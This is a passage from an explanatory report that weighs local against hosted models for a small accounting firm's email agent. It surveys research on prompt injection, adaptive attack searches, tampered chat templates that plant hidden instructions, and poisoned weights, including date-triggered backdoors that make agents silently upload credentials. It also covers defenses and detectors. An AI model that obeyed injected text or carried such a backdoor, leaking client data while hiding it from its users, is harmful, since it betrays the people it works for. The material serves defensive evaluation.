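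The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Its last row shows Climbing the Hill, an attacker model that other researchers trained in advance by rewarding successful injections.

| Attack | Attempts per scenario | Qwen3.6-35B, local | Claude Haiku 5.5, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack | 1 | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| Static attack, then one try per technique | Up to 133 | 24.4% | 5.2% |
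| Full AutoPI search | Up to 529 | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, rewriting only the static attack | Up to 601 | 68.2% | 6.2% |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 on Qwen, 100 on Haiku | 84.1% | 5.2% |

Qwen looks about two and a half times as easy to hijack as Haiku when tested with a single static attack, but the ratio rises to about seven after the full AutoPI search. The ratio rises because the search made attacks on Qwen more successful but gained almost nothing against Haiku.

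Qwen faced about 949 scenarios but Haiku faced only 97, so each of Haiku's rates reflects just four to six scenarios in which an attack succeeded. Given sampling error, Haiku's true rate under the full search could be from about 3% to 13%. The difference between the models under the static attack is therefore uncertain, but the difference under the adaptive attack is far too large to be chance.

The samples also contain different mixes of tasks, which makes the comparison less favorable to Haiku. AgentDojo's office tasks are the hardest to attack, and they made up 59% of Qwen's scenarios but only 41% of Haiku's. Excluding office tasks, the full search broke 73.6% of scenarios on Qwen and 10.5% on Haiku.

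The attacker had unusual advantages. It knew the user's task, saw the agent's tool calls and replies, and could try hundreds of times without anyone stepping in. Damianakis and Psounis added no defenses around either model in this comparison and ran Haiku with its standard API settings.

Haiku may look somewhat better than it should because the same Qwen model wrote all of AutoPI's attacks, and a more capable attacker can make a large difference. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that attacks on GPT-5 meant to work across many tasks succeeded 0.4% of the time when GPT-5-mini wrote them and 4.7% when GPT-5 did. Climbing the Hill is somewhat reassuring because it broke only five of Haiku's 97 scenarios, even though its developers trained it against strong hosted models.

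The AutoPI results also don't show that hosted models in general are this resistant. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's own figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent hosted model. An adaptive attacker broke 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts, and 64% when it used only a technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. Those scenarios were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they look more like Qwen's results than Haiku's. The firm should ask for evidence about the particular model rather than assume it is resistant because it is hosted.

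A firm that prefers Qwen could also run it with defenses. Damianakis and Psounis replayed successful attacks on 351 scenarios against each of three published defenses separately. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks still worked. The defenses also lowered the agent's success at its ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, which is a lot for an agent meant to save accountants time. AutoPI did not adapt its attacks to the defenses, so a real attacker would probably do better.

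### What an attacker gains by downloading the model

If the accounting firm runs an open-weight model, an attacker can download the same model and build an imitation of the firm's agent. The attacker can then try thousands of emails on the imitation, without the firm or anyone else seeing the failures, and send the firm only the one that works.

This kind of rehearsal also takes little compute. On Qwen3.6-35B, one AutoPI attempt takes about 0.6 seconds of GPU time, so all 529 attempts at a scenario take about five minutes. An attack that works should keep working until the firm changes its model.

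An attacker can also rehearse an attack on a hosted model by opening an account. But the provider charges for each attempt, may keep a record, and can suspend the account if it notices a pattern. It may also replace the model before the attacker has finished. An attacker who downloads a model's weights can rehearse for free and unobserved.

Attackers can improve their first attempt by practicing beforehand. The automated attacker PIMiner spent about two processor-hours building a library of strategies against Qwen3.6-35B. According to Damianakis and Psounis, its first attempt then broke 31.9% of scenarios, compared with 10.4% for the static attack. PIMiner had practiced on the same benchmark, which inflates its result. Climbing the Hill had trained against other models and still broke 42.6% of the scenarios on its first attempt, so an attacker doesn't need the target's exact weights to benefit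 from practice.

The weights also let an attacker calculate gradients, which estimate how each change to the input would affect the model's output. In principle, this is a serious advantage, because the attacker can surround an instruction with apparently meaningless characters and use the gradients to repeatedly adjust them so that the model is more likely to obey. With a closed model, only the provider can do this directly.

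Access to gradients helped attackers little in experiments that Hofer and colleagues published in June 2026. The researchers attacked Qwen3-4B, a very small open-weight model, on 80 combinations of AgentDojo tasks. The gradient method succeeded in 23 to 24% of trials, while a faster method that needed only the model's replies succeeded in about 45%. The faster method had one language model write candidate messages and another score the responses, then developed the most promising messages further.

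Hofer and colleagues then replaced the gradient information with random choices of characters. On the two groups of tasks where they tried this, the random version succeeded in about 33% of trials and the gradient version in about 25%. The gradients seem to have added nothing, at least with the computing time the researchers allowed.

This is good evidence, but only about one gradient method on one tiny model, and an attacker with more time might use the weights more effectively. Damianakis and Psounis also cite earlier work in which attackers with access to a model's internals bypassed each of the eight agent defenses tested more than half the time. But for an ordinary criminal, unlimited private attempts are probably more useful than the gradients.

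An attacker may not need hardware that can run the firm's model. Hofer and colleagues tried gradient attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B on larger models in the same family. The attacks succeeded in 22 to 36% of trials, even on a model with 235 billion parameters. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone with a single graphics card could therefore prepare an attack on a firm that runs a large Qwen model on a cluster.

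An attacker who rehearses still has to guess at everything except the model. Hofer and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the agent's tools and the format of its instructions. An outsider would not normally know these details about the accounting firm's agent, although an agent may reveal its tools when someone asks, as the one in Kahadze's test did. Even a perfect copy doesn't guarantee success. When Gray Swan reran the Arena's attacks, many failed on the same model they had worked on before. The firm can make the guessing harder at no cost by not advertising which model it uses, though this is weak protection.

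### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

Anyone can send email to the firm's inbox, so an attacker can try more than once. CAISI suggested in its earlier work on hijacking that testing attacks over multiple attempts may give more realistic results.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects the chances of another. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

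At the Arena's rate of 0.5% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. At the 4.8% rate for Kimi K2, it is 1 − 0.952^100, or about 99%. By this calculation, a persistent attacker has a substantial chance of hijacking even Claude Opus 4.5, although its per-attempt rate is almost ten times lower.

The Haiku results show why the first attempt's success rate can't be applied to later attempts. The static attack broke 4 of 97 scenarios, or 4.1%. If every later attempt had the same independent chance, 529 attempts per scenario would break practically all of them. Even with a chance of only 0.5% per attempt, they would break 93%. AutoPI's full search broke six scenarios, with only two successes in the roughly 44,000 attempts after the first 97.

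The formula fails because it applies the average success rate to every scenario, even though the rates differ widely. If an attack always succeeds in 5 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 95, the average success rate is 5% per attempt, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of breaking any given scenario within 100 attempts. But the attacker breaks the same 5 scenarios no matter how many attempts they make. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, using the average overstates how many will eventually break. Attempts also resemble each other, so a model that ignores one fake administrator message will probably ignore the next.

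The same thing happened in the Arena. Contestants averaged about 320 attempts per scenario against Opus 4.5. For a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts they would break about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 13 of 37 (35%). This is only a rough check because they didn't spread their effort evenly, but the gap is large.

The attack success rate for Qwen3.6-35B was also lower than the formula predicts, but it kept rising, from 10% of scenarios after one attempt to 43% after the full search. The firm can't tell from a single-attempt rate whether a model will behave like Haiku or like Qwen, so someone has to attack the model repeatedly to find out.

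The firm also can't tell from an average whether its own agent resembles the few scenarios where attacks succeed or the many where they fail. The agent does much the same work every day, so a message that hijacks it on one client's file will probably work again on the next. If the model resists attacks on that task, a hundred more emails may achieve nothing, although the attacker can always switch to a different goal.

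## Account for size, reasoning, compression and fine-tuning

A 40-person firm can easily run only small models itself, and a common claim is that small models are easier to manipulate. If that were reliably true, the accounting firm could judge a model's resistance to manipulation partly from its parameter count. The firm also has to decide whether to let the model reason before it acts, how far to compress the weights, and whether to fine-tune the model (train it further on the firm's own examples). Any of these choices might affect resistance too.

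### Model size

The best evidence for the claim comes from comparing models by the same developer, which presumably trains them in similar ways. In the Arena, the public hijacking contest, 1.3% of attempts succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest and presumably smallest of its family, compared with 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. But only Haiku reasoned before acting, and Anthropic may put more safety training into its most expensive model.

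Newer models from the same two leading developers show a similar pattern. In *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, Brooker (2026) planted false text in real notices that warn pilots of hazards such as closed runways. The planted text contradicted the notice's coded fields, for instance by announcing that a closed runway had reopened early. Brooker counted how often a model reported the planted text as fact.

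Results are less consistent in tests on command-line agents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models long tasks such as debugging and deploying software, with attacks hidden in the files and program output that the agents read. The table compares models within families. Rates are the share of attacked runs in which the attack worked, and only rates from the same test are comparable.

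| Family | Test | Smaller or cheaper model | Larger or costlier model | Other known differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Arena | Haiku, 1.3% | Opus, 0.5% | Only Haiku reasoned first |
| Claude 5.5 | Aviation notices | Haiku, 16% | Opus, 6% | |
| GPT-6 and 6.2 | Aviation notices | Luna, 40% | Astra, 13% | Version |
| Gemma 3 | Command line | 12B, 18.7% | 27B, 13.8% | |
| Llama 3 | Command line | 3B, 29.9% | 8B, 22.0% | Version |
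| Qwen2.5 | Command line | 14B, 20.9% | 32B, 25.7% | |
| GPT-5 | Command line | Nano, 8.4% | GPT-5, 26.3% | |

The larger model did better in five of the seven comparisons. GPT-5 did worse than the smaller model it was compared with, partly because it often mistook injected instructions for necessary steps in the user's task and carried them out. It also completed the user's task in 94% of attacked runs, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

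Other experiments also found larger models easier to attack. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested three Llama models without added defenses, and the most capable had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark compared. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were mostly easier to manipulate when ranking search results. This may be because models that are better at following instructions are also better at following those from an attacker.

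The type of attack matters as well. In *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed a blunt command to override its instructions in all 100 trials. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model never followed that command, but attacks that imitated the structure of the robot's input always succeeded against it. A large model can therefore be easier to attack than a small one, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

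Comparisons across developers find little connection between capability and resistance. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation between science scores and attack success in the Arena (r = −0.31). Differences in capability would therefore account for about a tenth of the variation in attack success (r² ≈ 0.1). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still turn up about 30% of the time (p = 0.3). Nguyen and colleagues found a similar correlation, −0.28, with scores on a test of general knowledge.

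The Arena's 13 models are too few to settle the question. Its result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.74 (strong) to +0.29. The Arena also measures capability rather than size, because most developers of closed models keep their parameter counts secret.

Brooker tested size directly by running the same attacks on seven open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded 52.9% to 63.9% of the time, depending on the model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest rate, but the rate for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was less than a percentage point lower. Each rate is based on about 140 responses, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the intervals all overlap.

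This is decent evidence against a large, steady effect of size, but a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Brooker didn't run this set without the attacks, so the rates may include ordinary mistakes. Two models could also write answers four times as long as the others could. The attack texts came from an earlier search against the same 8-billion-parameter model, which could have raised that model's rate.

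Who trained a model seems to matter more than its size. *IterInject* (2026) used an automated attacker that rewrote its injections after each failure. The attacker succeeded 17.5% of the time against a GLM model and 47.8% against a DeepSeek model. But a ranking of models may not carry over to the firm's own harness. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding harnesses with the same model and task, and only 22% worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second try in the original harness too.

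The aviation results are also a reason not to choose a small hosted model for its security. GPT-6 Luna passed on planted text in 40% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen3.8-27B and 33% for gpt-oss-20b, both of which the firm could run itself. The models Brooker tested had no tools, so the test measured whether they repeated false information, not whether they took harmful actions. Repeating a false filing deadline could still harm the accounting firm.

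The hosted models did have an advantage once Brooker added a rule that free text could not override the coded fields. On 40 notices with attacks written after the rule was final, none of the five hosted models passed on planted text or understated a hazard. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b each passed on planted text four times. Qwen3.8-27B also understated two hazards, and gpt-oss-20b understated seven. A written rule may therefore protect a small local model less than it protects a hosted one.

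### Why a weak model can look safe

A hijacking succeeds only if the agent obeys the attacker and completes the attacker's task. A model that often makes mistakes in its tool calls will also make them on that task, and a benchmark will count each failure as a successful defense.

In an extreme case from *DefenseComposer* (2026), an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 0% but completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. In one run without any attack, the user told it to read a file and follow the instructions there. The model wrote a plan in prose instead of the structured tool call that the harness needed, so nothing happened.

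The same effect can be harder to spot in a model that works some of the time. In the Meta-SecAlign tests, a static attack hijacked Qwen3-4B in 3.4% of AgentDojo scenarios and Qwen3.6-27B in 26.7%. The smaller model's lower rate may partly reflect weaker ability, since it completed only 43% of the users' tasks, compared with 90% for the larger one. On a simpler test, where the injected task required only a written answer, the two models were about equally vulnerable, with attacks succeeding in 97.3% of cases against the smaller model and 98.9% against the larger.

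The correction is to measure how often the model completes the attacker's task when the user asks for it directly. The firm would run the same task in the same harness with a harmless substitute, such as sending a dummy tax return to a test address. A harmless version matters because the model might refuse an openly criminal request for reasons that have nothing to do with injection. Then:

adjusted hijack rate ≈ hijack rate ÷ completion rate when asked directly

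Suppose a small model carries out the attacker's task in 4% of attacked runs and completes the same task in 10% of runs when asked directly. A large model has rates of 8% and 95%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an adjusted rate of 40% for the small model and about 8% for the large one, even though the small model carried out the attacker's task half as often.

The adjustment is rough, because an injection competes with the user's own request and may also include directions that help the model do the attacker's task. If a model almost never completes that task when asked, the test doesn't measure its resistance, and the firm should test again with an easier task.

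The unadjusted rate still describes the risk on the day of the test, since an agent that can't attach a file can't leak one that way. But that protection would disappear if the firm improved its harness or switched to a more capable model, and a real attacker could also try to make the agent do an easier task.

Unfinished runs can also make a capable model look more resistant to attack than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, of the 19 models that Nguyen and colleagues tested. They warn against interpreting this as resistance, because a spending limit had cut its runs short.

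### Reasoning before acting

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This may help a model detect that an instruction came from an email and not from the user. The reasoning also uses more computing time, which matters on a laptop.

When Gray Swan replayed successful attacks from the Arena after the contest, they worked 35% of the time on a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% on the version with it. The benefit of reasoning may be somewhat larger than this, because contestants developed some of the attacks against the reasoning version. But Moonshot released that version as a separate model, so its training could account for some of the difference.

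*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that open reasoning models generally resisted prompt injection better when they reasoned for longer. Its experiments gave the models an explicit specification of how to behave, which they could apply as they reasoned. An agent with vague standing instructions might benefit less from longer reasoning.

A newer comparison, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), found that turning reasoning on or off in Qwen3.6-27B had almost no effect on attack success. Static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in 26.7% of scenarios with reasoning and 26.9% without it. On a harder set of 1,838 fixed attacks, the rates were 52.4% and 50.8%. This comparison isolates reasoning better than the Kimi one because the weights were the same each time.

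Reasoning also didn't protect Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used it in the Arena and was still the easiest model to hijack. The firm can turn reasoning on if it improves the agent's work, but shouldn't rely on it for security unless the firm's own tests show a benefit.

### Compression

A firm that runs a model on a laptop or a single graphics card will probably use a compressed (quantized) copy, but the published attack results may come from the full-precision model. Compression introduces small rounding errors across billions of weights, which can change what the model does, and it may not affect the model's ordinary abilities and its resistance to attack equally.

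There is little direct evidence on how compression affects prompt injection. In the SecPO experiments, Chen and colleagues compressed Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits per weight to 8. Static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in 26.9% of scenarios before compression and 11.2% after. This doesn't establish that compression makes models safer, because the compressed model may simply have become worse at using tools. The comparison doesn't report how often it completed the users' tasks. The compressed model also ran on a different inference server, llama.cpp, which can change how the model receives its context or how the harness reads its tool calls.

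Eight bits is also fairly mild compression. The laptop version of Gemma 4 12B uses only about 4.5 bits per parameter. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B and 47.0% of the time on the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter version. The two models differ in both size and precision, so this comparison can't separate the effect of compression from that of size.

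*AGENTQ* (2026) reviews work showing that quantization can undo safety training that makes a model forget dangerous material. Forgetting such material isn't the same as resisting injection, but the finding shows that a compressed copy can behave differently from the original in ways that matter. The firm should therefore test the exact file it will run, on the inference server it will use.

### Fine-tuning

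The accounting firm might want to fine-tune a model on its past correspondence so that drafts sound like its own letters. But even harmless training examples can weaken a model's earlier safety training. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained on harmless demonstrations of web browsing and programming became better at ordinary tasks, but also carried out more harmful requests and refused fewer. The same happened with closed models fine-tuned to write code.

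Two later papers, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), review similar findings for standard instruction-following examples. Filters for harmful content can't easily catch the examples responsible, because nothing in them looks harmful.

All this evidence concerns refusals of harmful requests. A model could refuse to write malware and still obey an instruction hidden in an email to forward a tax return to a stranger, because forwarding a document is a normal office task. Fine-tuning may well weaken resistance to hidden instructions too, since that resistance also depends on learned behavior, but these experiments didn't measure it.

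Fine-tuning on the firm's own letters could also teach the model to treat requests in emails as instructions, if the examples show it doing whatever clients ask for by email. Putting a few sample letters in the agent's standing instructions instead would avoid this risk and might be enough to get the style right.

Small choices in training data can affect a model's resistance to prompt injection. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues trained a Llama model to ignore injections, attacks on one benchmark succeeded 4.0% of the time if the model itself had written the example answers, and 36.2% if GPT-5 had written them. Malicious examples can do more damage, and *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) found that they could defeat training meant to make a model put its user's instructions first. A firm that fine-tunes a model should test it against the same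 attacks before and after, and keep the original weights in case resistance falls.

### Quesma's test of a small local model

The difference between harmful requests and injection also matters for a widely read test of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open-weight model. *The security paradox of local LLMs* (Migdal, 2025), an article for the software company Quesma, reported that the model complied up to 95% of the time with a disguised request to write a backdoor. The prompt asked for a simple web server with a playful hidden feature that would let anyone who knew about it run code on the server. It also told the model not to mention the feature in its summary.

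The 95% figure comes from 100 runs of the most successful prompt. Other versions worked in 86% of 800 runs. A second attack, which distracted the model with a rapid series of questions before asking for dangerous code, worked 43.5% of the time. The samples are large enough to show that gpt-oss-20b readily writes dangerous code when asked.

But Migdal gave the model the requests directly, as a user would, instead of hiding them in a document the model was reading for another purpose. Migdal argues that attackers could plant such text in documentation or online discussions, which is plausible, but Migdal didn't test that step. A model that failed the test completely might still ignore the same text in a web page.

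The comparison with frontier models is also weak, because Migdal ran only "limited spot checks" of GPT-5 and doesn't report the number of trials. GPT-5 seemed to resist the first attack, and the second succeeded less often. The test is a good reason to review code written by gpt-oss-20b, but it doesn't show how much easier local models are to hijack.

### Open models trained to resist injection

An operator can also choose an open-weight model trained specifically to ignore injections, the best known of which is Meta SecAlign. Its training relies on message roles, the labels that mark whether text came from the user or from somewhere else. SecAlign adds a role for untrusted data, and the harness has to assign that role to emails, web pages and other outside material.

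The training examples are simple. One has a user asking for a recipe, with the name of a dish as the data, and an unrelated question about yoga inserted next to the dish. The preferred response, *y⁺*, gives the recipe. The rejected response, *y⁻*, answers the question about yoga. Training then minimizes this quantity:

−log σ( β · [ log( π(*y⁺*|*x*) / π₀(*y⁺*|*x*) ) − log( π(*y⁻*|*x*) / π₀(*y⁻*|*x*) ) ] )

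Here *x* is the input with the injection, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed constant. The quantity shrinks as training makes the recipe more probable, relative to the yoga answer, than it was under the original model.

This worked very well against static attacks. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% of scenarios to 1.9% on AgentDojo, and from 53.8% to 0.5% on another agent benchmark. But when Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues used the weights to tailor attacks to the model, 47% still succeeded on a simple text task, down from 98% for the original Llama model. They say that strong adaptive attacks still work.

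Meta SecAlign's poor result in the Arena fits with this. But the Arena didn't include the original Llama model, so its results can't show how much the extra training helped.

The formula above discourages the new model from straying too far from the original model's behavior on injected text, but the original model obeys injections. SecPO, a newer method from some of the same researchers, calculates π₀ from the same input without the injection, so the new model stays close to how the original behaves when nobody is attacking it. SecPO also trains on much stronger attacks. For each example, an attacker model makes up to 240 attempts to find an injection that works on the current version of the model.

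The table shows what each method did for Qwen3.6-27B. The attack rates are shares of scenarios.

| Test | No added training | Meta SecAlign method | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, static attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| 1,838 fixed attacks on varied agent tasks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo user tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

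Meta SecAlign cut the attack success rate by more than 90% on the static test but barely changed it on the adaptive one, so a firm that ran only the static test would have badly misjudged the method. SecPO reduced both rates, and the model remained just as useful. The adaptive test covered only 80 scenarios, and attacks succeeded in seven, so the true rate could be from about 4% to 17%. SecPO also raised the average cost of a successful attack from about $6 to $35. That might discourage someone attacking many small firms, but probably not someone who wants a particular client's records.

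Most of the attacks that still worked presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. In about half of the successful attacks on the varied agent tasks, the agent also finished the user's task. At the accounting firm, an attacker might tell the agent that it must send a client's file to an outside service before it can answer a tax question. If the agent then answered correctly, an accountant who saw only the answer might not notice that the file had been sent.

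SecPO looks like the strongest option here for a firm that wants a small local model, but it is new and its developers ran these tests. Meta SecAlign also looked strong until researchers used better attacks. The main SecPO experiments were run with reasoning off and excluded attacks that use the model's weights to calculate gradients, although anyone can download those weights.

Chen and colleagues have released SecPO versions of Qwen3.6-27B and the newer Qwen3.8-27B, and a compressed copy of the Qwen3.6 version runs on a single high-end graphics card. The firm would have to confirm that its harness supports the extra role for untrusted data. If the harness put a client's email in an ordinary user message, the model could not reliably distinguish the email from the accountant's instructions, and the firm could lose much of the training's benefit.

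## Check the model files and their origin

The tests so far cover models as their developers released them. But the accounting firm might download an altered copy, or a developer could have trained a hidden behavior into the original. A model download has several parts, and an attacker can tamper with any of them.

| Part | What it does | What tampering could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine what the model writes | Add a hidden behavior |
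| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbered pieces the model works on, and back | Change words on the way in or out, such as an address in a tool call |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions, messages and tool results into the text the model reads | Insert extra instructions |
| Configuration | Describes the model's structure and default settings | Change those settings, or point the server to a code file |
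| Code, with some models | Runs a design that the inference server doesn't support | Do anything the server's account can do |

Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that developers typically publish full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed copies that people run. In April 2026 Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, had about 180,000 repositories with files in GGUF, a format that packs compressed weights, tokenizer and template into one file. A firm that wants a small local model may well download a copy made by someone it doesn't know.

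### Files that can run code

Some model files can give an attacker control of a machine as soon as a program loads them. The main example is pickle, Python's format for saving data. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the saved data, and an attacker can add a step that runs a command. A safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of their layout, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file. GGUF also stores weights as plain data, but its chat template is a small program that the inference server runs on every request.

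A safe format is not enough if the server has a flaw. Fogel and colleagues cite CVE-2024-34359, which let a malicious template run any code on a machine using llama-cpp-python until the maintainers fixed it in 2024.

A more recent case is CVE-2026-41523, a flaw in the inference server vLLM. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, vLLM used a Python assertion for a security check while loading part of a model. Python skips assertions when it runs in optimized mode, so anyone who published a malicious model on Hugging Face could run code on a server that loaded the model in that mode. Version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw.

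Servers running Python in its ordinary mode were not vulnerable, so the flaw probably affected few operators. But the attacker didn't need to reach the server over the network, so a firewall against incoming connections would not have helped. Protecting a running server from flaws that attackers exploit over the network is a separate task from choosing files.

### Tampered chat templates

A template is easier to tamper with than the weights, because the attacker doesn't have to train anything. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 open-weight models. When a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, the template placed a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's own.

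In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. The models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the user added "please answer precisely", and hardly changed otherwise. On AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks used in earlier comparisons, tampered templates hijacked gpt-oss-20b in 69% of triggered runs and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model in 61%. Without the trigger, the rate was below 1%. A defense that marks untrusted text for the model made no difference, because the hidden instruction was part of the trusted text.

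The researchers also gave a browser agent a shopping task with a test payment card. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. The trigger was the checkout form, so the attacker never had to contact the victim. An attacker targeting accountants could choose "tax return" as the trigger.

Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the tampered files because the scans look for malware and unsafe pickle files, and the tampered templates contained only ordinary template commands. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running local models, but neither company had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

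An operator can find this kind of tampering by comparing the downloaded template, line by line, with the one in the developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues doubt that this would work on a large scale, because many organizations customize their templates for good reasons. It is easier for a firm that runs one model and has customized nothing, because the firm can investigate every difference. It can also configure the inference server to use the official template instead of the one in the file.

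### Backdoors in the weights

Nobody can read a model's weights line by line. A backdoored model has learned to behave normally until a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a topic, appears in its input. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that when Anthropic planted such backdoors, several types of later safety training failed to remove them.

Planting a backdoor may take very little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, so adding clean data did not prevent the attack.

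Both open and closed models are at risk of backdoors, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where outsiders can plant documents. But a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is only a nuisance, and one that makes it steal files may be harder to plant.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen models to steal credentials during software tasks in which the agent runs commands. If the date in the agent's instructions was before 2026, the agent did its work normally. If the date was in 2026, it also uploaded the user's credentials in at least 99.6% of requests. None of its replies in the main test mentioned the upload.

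This attack took more poisoned data than the gibberish attack did. In 161 training runs on the smaller model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and the attack often worked at about 1,000. The attacker also controlled the whole fine-tuning process, which someone who publishes fine-tuned or compressed models can do but an outsider planting web pages cannot.

### How well detection works

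Ordinary benchmarks don't help detect poisoned models, though specialized methods do better. On 18 ordinary benchmarks, the SilentCall models scored about the same as models trained the same way without the poisoned examples.

Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner relies on this. It prompts the model with formatting markers from its chat template, which can make it repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests likely phrases for signs of a trigger, such as a sudden drop in the randomness of the output.

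Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. Pallakonda and colleagues raise the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, and check whether it makes the malicious tool call without the trigger.

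| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Found 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones | Works best when the trigger produces a fixed response |
| Imitation by a clean model | Ranked trigger-related prompts far above chance for all eight planted backdoors | Needs a training run and someone to interpret the ranking |
| Reading the weights | Identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Tested on two small models; failed when the attacker trained the model to evade it |
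| High temperature | Malicious call appeared in 2 to 4% of ordinary requests at the highest setting, and never with clean models | The researchers already knew which call to look for |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports impressive results for the scanner, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. A backdoored model may also lack the memorization the scanner depends on. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried to make one of their own backdoored models leak its training examples, only 1 of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. Their test was also somewhat favorable, because they made sure the pool of prompts included a few topics close to the triggers.

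The groups tested mostly different backdoors, so these figures don't show which method is best. *ToxScreen* (2026) should make comparisons easier, since it provides roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing detectors.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* raises a more basic objection, that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Every model has countless harmless behaviors that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins by asking for Spanish. A detector that looks for any conditional behavior will flag many of these.

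The accounting firm most fears an agent that sends client files to a stranger, and it can watch for that action without knowing the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor checks each tool call before it runs. It caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. All the malicious uploads used the same command, so the monitor might miss uploads that use a different one.

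### Backdoors in released models

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and none reported finding a malicious backdoor in a widely used model. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no case in which a dormant implant in an agent later activated and caused widespread destruction. But Matsuoka was looking for that whole sequence of events, not auditing popular models.

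The closest thing to a real case is political censorship. Haselhorst and colleagues' method ranked sensitive political topics far above chance in the released Qwen2.5-7B model. That suggests the model treats those topics differently, which is very different from stealing files.

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor would be hard to find. The developer of a popular model would risk its business by planting one, while a stranger who uploads a compressed copy under a throwaway account would risk much less. The firm should therefore probably worry more about who repackaged its model than about who trained it.

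### The dispute over Chinese models

Others put much more weight on who trained the model. In *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent*, Gold (2026) points out that a coding agent runs commands the model writes, so whoever controls the model can in effect run code on the user's machine. He would use a model only from a company whose software he would willingly install, and for him no open-weight developer meets that standard. He trusts Anthropic and OpenAI not to be deliberately malicious because they have a lot to lose and are subject to US courts.

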